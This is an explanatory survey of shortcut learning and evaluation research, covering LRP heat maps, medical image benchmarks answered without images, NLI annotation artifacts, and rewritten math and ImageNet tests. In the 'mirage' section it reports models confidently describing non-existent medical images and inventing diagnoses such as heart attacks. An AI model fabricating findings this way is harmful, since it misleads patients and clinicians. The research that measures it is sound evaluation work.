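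They give two reasons why only one classifier picked up the tag. The Fisher vector method describes eight regions of the image separately, which makes it easy to learn that one corner matters. The network had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so it relied less on the small PASCAL set.

The title of the 2019 paper refers to Clever Hans, the horse that read his questioners' faces. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for any model that relies on a shortcut.

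### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels. LRP first runs the network forwards and stores the value of every unit. It then takes the score for one class, such as "horse", as the relevance of the output unit. It divides that relevance among the units that fed the output unit, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the division layer by layer back to the pixels.

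If unit i has the value xᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j and the sum over k covers everything that feeds into j. The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so no relevance appears or disappears between layers. This is the conservation property. It means that the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output score.

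Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 for a horse-like outline and x₂ = 2 for a tag. It has two hidden units, which output zero whenever their sum is negative:

- h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ = 5
- h₂ = 4x₁ − x₂ = 2

The "horse" score is 2h₁ + 2h₂ = 14. The relevance of h₁ is the 10 it contributes to this score, and the relevance of h₂ is the 4 it contributes. The outline adds 1 to h₁ and the tag adds 4, so the relevance of 10 splits into 2 for the outline and 8 for the tag. The outline adds 4 to h₂ and the tag adds −2, so the relevance of 4 splits into 8 for the outline and −4 for the tag. The outline's total relevance is 2 + 8 = 10 and the tag's is 8 − 4 = 4, which add up to the score of 14.

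The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Users therefore choose among several variants, one of which counts only positive contributions. With that variant, h₂ in the example passes all its relevance to the outline, which gets 2 + 4 = 6, while the tag gets 8. The total is still 14, but the tag now has more relevance than the outline.

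| Input | Relevance, basic rule | Relevance, positive contributions only | Fall in the score if the input is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Tag | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Neither rule matches both of the actual falls in the score. Conservation guarantees that the shares add up, but the individual shares can still be wrong. The edited photographs are therefore stronger evidence than the heat map that the classifier used the tag.

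The maps that revealed the tag did not satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues used a variant that adds a constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, which loses or creates some relevance. They chose this variant because it did best in a test where they replaced image features with random ones, starting with those with the highest relevance in the map, and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. The score fell faster than when they replaced features in random order.

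### Grouping heat maps to find unknown strategies

A person can inspect a few dozen heat maps but not thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so someone only has to look at a few examples from each.

SpRAy computes an LRP map for every image of a class and shrinks it, in this study to 20 by 20 cells. It then links each map to the ones most similar to it. The links form a matrix W, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, the eigenvalues of L = D − W reveal the groups, because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Four maps that form two separate pairs, for example, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues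 near zero followed by a jump. (The study used a normalised version of L, to compare classes of different sizes.)

SpRAy found four ways that the Fisher vector classifier recognised a horse. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other tournament scenery, and two used the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves did not isolate the tagged ones, because the tag covers so few pixels.

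The researchers already knew about the tag, so SpRAy's findings in the deep network are a better test of the method. Because the network needs square images, they had filled the empty strips above and below wide photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes in flight, this produced smooth blue bands. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane maps whose relevance was on these bands, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

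They then changed the filling. Random noise lowered the network's "aeroplane" score more than any other filling they tried, and strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score on pictures without aeroplanes. The bands did affect the network's output, though Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the network did not depend mainly on them. This finding also corrects the 2015 paper, which had concluded that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its surroundings.

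SpRAy still needs a person to recognise that a group is suspicious. Because it compares where relevance falls, it works best for cues that stay in one part of the image. A cue that moves around or affects the whole image would probably not form a clear group.

### Heat maps that survive the loss of the network's knowledge

A heat map can look convincing because it traces the outlines in the picture, regardless of how the network uses them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random values in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. This progressively destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change along the way.

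The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. These maps changed when the weights were randomized, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, stayed almost the same. Some methods gave mixed results. For example, when the researchers multiplied the gradient by the pixel values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, although the signed values soon had no correlation with the original ones.

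In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such networks can only memorise, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Yet multiplying the gradient by the input produced maps in which a handwritten digit was clearly visible. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps.

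The 2018 study did not test LRP, but in networks like the one in the worked example, LRP's basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. In that example, the gradients are 10 for the outline and 2 for the tag, and the inputs are 1 and 2, so the results are 10 and 4. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also found that an LRP map still showed a bird after several blocks of weights had become random.

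Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested LRP directly in *When Explanations Lie* and found a more serious problem. With the rule that counts only positive contributions, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical. They attribute this to the backward steps, each of which replaces relevances with weighted averages, because repeated averaging removes differences. If two units send 90% and 10% of their relevance to the same place, and every layer shrinks the difference between such shares by 20%, only about 11% of the difference is left after ten layers. As a result, the last layers, which decide between cat and dog, hardly affect the map.

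Sixt and colleagues found the same convergence with a common setting that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used this setting for the deep network. The network's map of the horse and rider may therefore reflect what its early layers respond to in any picture, so it is weak evidence that the network recognised the horse by its body. This criticism applies less to the Fisher vector map, which came from a different rule and passed through only a few steps.

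### The defence of LRP

Several of LRP's developers replied in Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that a good map should depend on the network's weights, but argue that the check is a poor way to rank methods because it gives a good score to any map that changes a great deal, and pure noise changes the most. They prove that a map whose values before and after randomisation are uncorrelated gets close to the best possible score on the usual similarity measure.

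They also show that randomising the later layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers do not respond to a lake or a lawn, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave these areas blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, a network with connections that skip over layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes after randomising a layer correlated significantly with the scores before, so a map that changed completely would be wrong.

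Finally, they covered parts of each image with a blurred copy and compared the change in the network's output with the map. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient methods that pass the sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also supports the defence, finding that the result of the check depends on the task and that both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass a modified version.

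The reply is a convincing argument against using the check to rank methods, but a weaker answer to Sixt and colleagues. Unresponsive early layers explain why the maps for "cat" and "spaniel" leave the same areas blank, but not why they agree almost exactly everywhere else. LRP also has many settings, and a good result with one does not show that another works.

### Looking for a shortcut without knowing what it is

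A heat map drew attention to the copyright tag on the horse photographs, though nobody was looking for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked how often this can be expected. They planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class in training.

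To confirm that a model used the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did. They then made heat maps with four methods, including Guided Backpropagation but not LRP, and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The ideal map for a spurious model puts all the relevance on the shortcut.

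| Bone-age maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on marked images, and the ideal map | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on unmarked images | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on marked images | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The methods located a visible tag fairly well in images that contained one, but they did badly on blur. They also raised false alarms. When a normal model processed an image with a tag, the similarity between its map and one that puts all relevance on the tag was still 0.46 to 0.61. Relevance on a tag therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

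The comparison on unmarked images represents a user who doesn't know about the shortcut and has no picture that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a user. Their evidence is strongest for Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.75. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 with the tag, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. It is hard to judge whether a user would notice the difference without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ.

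They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers for the spurious model.

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
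| Score for concepts chosen by the user (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the model. The heat map lowered the median from 4 to 3 even without a warning, so it made people more doubtful but did not help them find the fault. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for the same situation. Its outlook is more hopeful, since according to its subtitle some explanations "may be effective".

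The study does not contradict the discovery of the horse tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues had heat maps for a whole test set, and a fifth of its horse pictures contained the tag, which was visible and usually in the same corner. A shortcut is easiest to find with heat maps under these conditions. They could easily have missed a blurred background, or a shortcut that was absent from the images they inspected.

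### Models trained without labels

The tag became a shortcut because the training data paired it with the label "horse". Many current systems build on models that learn from unlabelled data, and it was unclear whether these models would have the same problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn what normal images look like and flag unusual ones. It compared heat maps with human markings of the defects and found that every model it studied sometimes flagged an image for the wrong reason. Combining several models reduced the effect because they went wrong in different ways.

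Kauffmann and colleagues extended this to unsupervised learning more broadly in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version 2025). Using tools based on LRP, they found that the effect is widespread. This particularly concerns them because many later applications may build on one unsupervised model, and each can inherit its shortcuts. Their evidence comes from the same family of methods that Sixt and colleagues criticised, so it is most persuasive where changing the input confirms what the map suggests.

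### Attribution methods in 2026

Researchers still do not agree on how to tell whether an attribution is faithful to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures, which are not equivalent. One removes the highest-rated features and records the drop in the output, another keeps only those features, and a third checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Methods designed to make the scores add up this way pass the third test automatically. In the worked example, the scores from both LRP rules add up to 14, but each rule gives a different input the higher score.

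*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions: the scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed input must be of a kind the model saw in training. It argues that gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure tiny changes while people care about large ones, and that methods that blank out parts of the input fail the second. The tag experiment does well on the second condition because four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so a photograph with the tag edited out was not unusual for the classifier.

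*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (October 2026) tested how well SHAP, a popular method that divides an output among features, predicts the effects of changing those features. It examined 116 features inside a model, not pixels. The correlation between SHAP's importance ratings and the measured effects was 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network. SHAP did not significantly predict whether a feature would push the output up or down. With the linear classifier, reading off the weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

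### Where the evidence lay

Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of the input contributed to a score. In the Fisher vector classifier's maps for sheep, most of the relevance fell on the animal, and Bach and colleagues' measure of reliance on the background was low. They concluded that the classifier responded to the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's shape. But the map alone could not establish this, since wool and outline occupy the same part of the picture.

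LRP calculates a relevance score for every unit between the input and the output. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that most earlier work kept only the scores for the input. A heat map of a sum such as 47 + 38 could highlight all four digits whether the network added them or looked up the answer. Only tracing the components in between could show which it had done.

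## Medical image questions answered without the image

Medical benchmarks for vision-language models, which take text and images as input and answer in text, pair an X-ray, scan or photograph with a question and, usually, a few answer options. The researchers who blacked out skin lesions left the rest of the photograph visible, but a vision-language model can be tested with the whole image removed because it still receives the question. If a model still scores well without the images, its benchmark score is poor evidence that it can read them.

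The text can lead to the right answer in several ways. A question may describe the patient's age and symptoms, or reveal that there is a mass by asking where it is. Some diagnoses are much more common than others. The right option may also differ from the wrong ones in style or detail, and *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that models beat chance when they were given only the options, without the question or image. A model may also have memorized the published item during training.

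### Stress tests of leading models

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from questions published by the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question gives a short case description and one or more images. The researchers also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many of these ask only for the diagnosis and offer five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

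| Model | JAMA, with and without images | NEJM, with and without images | 175 image-dependent items, with and without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6%, 82.9% | 80.9%, 67.6% | 66.3%, 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8%, 74.9% | 80.0%, 65.0% | 67.4%, 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8%, 82.7% | 80.9%, 67.0% | 61.7%, 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5%, 78.4% | 75.9%, 66.5% | 58.9%, 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9%, 68.9% | 66.9%, 37.3% | 46.3%, 3.4% |

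The JAMA result is the least surprising, because clinicians rated most of those questions as solvable from the text. The results on the 175 selected items are harder to explain, because four of the models scored too far above chance without the image for it to plausibly be luck. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor should without the image.

Gu and colleagues then altered the answer options to find out what the models were using. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's image-free score from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they read as a sign that models rely on the position of the answer. The evidence for this is thin, because the drop amounts to ten questions and o4-mini's score did not change. With images, shuffling raised GPT-5's score by 4.6 points, which they accept may be random variation.

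Gu and colleagues also replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. GPT-5's score without images fell steadily as more options were replaced, reaching 20.0%, exactly chance, when all four were replaced. If the model had merely favoured common diagnoses, it should still have scored somewhat above chance, because the right answer was still listed. The models apparently relied on the original set of options. They may have memorised the published question and recognised it by its options, or the original wrong options may have hinted at the right answer, since question writers choose alternatives that resemble it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

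### How to read an image-removed score

*LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, scored 53.9% on the PMC-VQA benchmark and 36.5% without the images. By subtraction, the images account for 17.4 points, or 32% of the original score. Each question has four options, so guessing would account for 25 of the remaining 36.5 points, leaving 11.5 for clues in the text.

This underestimates how much the image helps, because a model that can solve more questions has fewer left to guess. Suppose the model can solve a share k of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. Under this assumption, the model can solve 15.3% of the questions without the image and 38.5% with it.

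| Source of correct answers, per 100 questions | Simple subtraction | Allowing for fewer guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Text | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| Image | 17.4 | 23.2 |
| Total | 53.9 | 53.9 |

By this estimate, the image accounts for 43% of the correct answers instead of 32%. Neither figure is exact, because models rarely guess evenly among the options.

The difference between a model's scores with and without images also hides the questions it gets right only without them. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing examinations, with and without the images, and recorded both results for every question. The images raised the score of Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, by only 0.3 points. But it got 8.3% of the questions right only with the images and 8.0% right only without them, so the images affected its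 answers, about as often for the worse as for the better. With the images, the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models gained between 22% and 28% of the questions and lost less than 6%.

How much the images helped depended heavily on the examination. Removing them lowered commercial models' scores by 5.7 points on questions for physicians and by 39.8 points on questions for public health nurses. The physicians' questions tend to describe the case in words, while nearly all the illustrated nursing questions depend on charts, tables and similar material that the text does not repeat.

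Refusals also distort the result of subtracting a model's score without the image from its score with it. By this measure, the image accounts for 42.9 of GPT-4o's 46.3 points on Gu and colleagues' 175 items, but only 28.6 of GPT-5's 66.3. GPT-4o's difference is larger because it declined to guess without the image, not because it read images better. A model that answers correctly both with and without the image may still have used the image when it had one, and the subtraction misses this.

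### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Some models answer as if the missing image were there. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this the mirage effect. They sent models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image. On average across 20 categories, the models described the non-existent image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

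Gemini 3 Pro was asked about five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without being given any. It often invented serious diagnoses, including heart attacks and melanomas. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so the experiment resembles a failed upload more than a user forgetting to attach one. The rate of invented diagnoses varies considerably with the set-up. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini fabricated diagnoses in 18% of cases with omitted images, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

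To assess how such answers affect benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and call the result the mirage score. Four leading models averaged 70% to 80% across six benchmarks. This ratio is easy to misread because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. Qwen3-VL-4B in the example above would have a mirage score of 68%, although it beat chance by only 11.5 points without images. On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark whose test questions here are all yes-or-no, a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 71%.

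They also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding images, but their own counts show two exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.1%) on the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA without images and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark of expert medical questions, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

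ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test items. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. This is a serious fault in the benchmark, but it does not show that the multimodal models used the same patterns, since they may not have had this training.

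GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model in "mirage mode" draws on hidden patterns that it does not use when guessing. They acknowledge that this explanation is a hypothesis, and the comparison changed only the prompt. The lower scores also mean that benchmark designers who ask models to guess may miss many questions that need no image.

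Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, but much of that would happen by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The text of the remaining questions also tends to mislead models. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the cleaning, below the 20% expected from random choice, so the new score cannot simply measure how well it interprets images. Asadi and colleagues advise using B-Clean only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

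### Half a question in language inference

Researchers who work on text found this problem years earlier. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels whether the hypothesis must be true, might be true or cannot be true given the premise. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to choose the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on the SNLI benchmark, where always choosing the most frequent label gets 34.3%. On the two test sets of a second benchmark, MultiNLI, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, where always choosing the most frequent label gets about 35%.

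The clues came from the people paid to write the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, they often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping. To write something that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The problem was common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work in which models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most frequent label on six of ten datasets.

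Gururangan and colleagues then retested strong models that take both sentences as input. The best model scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But 72.7% is a good score on items where those clues failed, and it is hard to reach without using the premise.

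*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by editing the premise to change the correct label while keeping the hypothesis the same. Models trained on both sentences could use the premise to override the clues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some full-input models do rely on the clues, depending on the task and dataset. A partial-input score, like the scores of the networks trained without the lesion, therefore measures how well part of the input predicts a benchmark's answers, not how a model uses the full input.

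### Medical knowledge and the use of real images

A model that answers correctly without the image may be using real medical knowledge, such as which diseases fit which symptoms. Doctors also use a patient's history to narrow down a diagnosis before they look at a scan. *OpenMedReason* (2026) found that blank images lowered five models' accuracy by roughly 25%, and that the medical facts in their written reasoning suffered much less than the descriptions of the image. But medical knowledge does not explain every result. A small text-only model beat radiologists on ReXVQA, even though the radiologists had both medical knowledge and the X-ray.

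There is also good evidence that models use images when they have them. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score with images rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, while its score without images fell to chance. The model could rule out the irrelevant diseases only when it had the image.

Another test replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's score dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%, which the paper presents as a sign of brittle visual understanding. However, a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and scored at most 17%. GPT-5 changed its answer to fit the new image about half the time.

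Text can still override what a model gets from the image. *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports o3's accuracy on cases that models had been able to answer from the image alone. That accuracy fell from 84% to 28% when a misleading case description accompanied the image.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) has the best controls. The researchers asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. The correct answer for the new X-ray was sometimes the same and sometimes the opposite. A model that uses the image properly should change its answer only when the correct answer changes. The researchers also tested language models that never received an image, to measure how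 well the questions could be answered from the text alone. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%.

| Model | Correct answers that changed, same label | Correct answers that changed, opposite label | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 61.0% |
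| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 57.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 0% | 0% | 53.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the label changed, so they did not depend on the finding. The top three models did use the X-ray, but when it was replaced with one showing the opposite, they repeated about half of their previously correct answers. In some of those cases, they may have misread the new X-ray rather than ignored it. Ordinary accuracy would not have shown these differences. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, the text-only MedGemma scored 91.8%, ahead of Gemma-4-26B.

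A model may also react to the wrong part of an image, as skin-cancer classifiers did with rulers. To test for this, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. For comparison, they blacked out a box of the same size at a matching position, usually on the other side of the chest. For the three models that used the X-ray, covering the finding changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of correct answers, while covering the comparison box changed between 9.6% and 15.3%. The models were using the marked region, but most of their correct answers stayed the same when it was covered.

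## Public tests rewritten with new questions

To find out how much a public test score depends on memorised answers, researchers can write a new test by the same method and compare the scores. A lower score on the new test may mean that models had memorised the old questions, or that researchers had picked models that happened to do well on them. It may also mean only that the new questions are harder, and most disputes about these comparisons are about whether they are.

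### ImageNet rebuilt

The best-known case is ImageNet, a benchmark in which classifiers sort photographs into 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models on the same test images. Results on new images went against the conventional view that any drop in accuracy would come from adaptive overfitting.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's original procedure to make a new test of 10,000 images. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to select the ones that showed the right object. They also made a new CIFAR-10 test of 2,000 images. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance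 can shift a score by about one point either way.

They split the difference between the two error rates into three parts. If S is the old test, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the populations of images behind them, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is any difference between the two kinds of image, and the third is sampling error. Overfitting cannot be separated from a difference in the images using one model's scores, so Recht and colleagues compared models from across a decade. The later models came after many more rounds of tuning on the old test, so if tuning had only fitted models to those images, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new ones.

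It grew slightly instead. The ImageNet scores lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model with 80% on the original ImageNet test would get 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get 57.5%, so a 10-point lead becomes 11.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the same lead would become 16.9 points. The ranking barely changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, and AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, came 64th on both tests.

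Harder images alone could produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². Accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images lower the value inside Φ by 0.35 for every classifier, one that scored 80% on the old test scores 69% on the new one, and one that scored 60% scores 46%. Both drops are roughly the size observed, and the more accurate classifier loses less.

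They also had evidence that small choices in building a test change its difficulty. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who selected it as an example of its class. This share averaged 71% for the original images and 73% for the new test. They built another test from the photographs that workers selected most often, which averaged 93%. Models scored about 2 points higher on it than on the original. Both new tests contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between them.

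The study is therefore strong evidence against the worst form of adaptive overfitting, in which progress on the benchmark is an illusion. As Recht and colleagues point out, it does not exclude a form that causes about the same drop in every model. The drop still matters. In their check on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, so the new images seem harder only for the models.

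### School mathematics with fresh problems

ImageNet classifiers trained on a known set of photographs that did not include the test images. Language models train on web text, which may include the questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems that has been public since 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI wrote an imitation of GSM8K called GSM1k to find out how much this matters.

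Human writers produced 2,108 problems without help from a language model. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After a further quality check, the team removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since models make more mistakes with big numbers. This left 1,205 problems.

Zhang and colleagues then checked that the two tests were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

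The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8%. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. Some Claude models did slightly better. The models that dropped could still solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, dropped 6% but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters.

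To test whether memorisation explained the drops, the researchers measured how readily each model would generate the GSM8K test text. For a text of c characters, they computed

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each fragment after reading the ones before it. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text from their training data. The rank correlation between this measure and the drop was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link stronger, but the analysis itself gives it as the correlation.)

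Memorisation therefore only partly explains the drops in score. Llemma, a mathematics model with public training data, was trained on a few GSM8K problems and gave the test text a high probability, but its score hardly dropped on the new questions. Math-Shepherd, a version of a Mistral model, gave the text a low probability, but its score had one of the largest drops. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this gave Math-Shepherd the correct chains of reasoning without the problems themselves.

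Zhang and colleagues offer two reasons why the leading models' scores did not drop. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Strong models also have less room to drop, because if a model can really solve 95% of such problems, memorising the test can add at most 5 points. The absence of a drop is therefore good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but it is no evidence that the model had not seen the test.

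### New names, new numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM1k used only new problems, while researchers at Apple kept the structure of old problems and changed the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with variable names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also made harder versions with extra clauses that change the calculation, and versions with an irrelevant clause. In one of these, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted those five from the total.

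| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

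Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Their main evidence was the sharp drop in scores when they added irrelevant clauses to the questions. They also cited the lower scores with new numbers and the spread of scores across the 50 sets.

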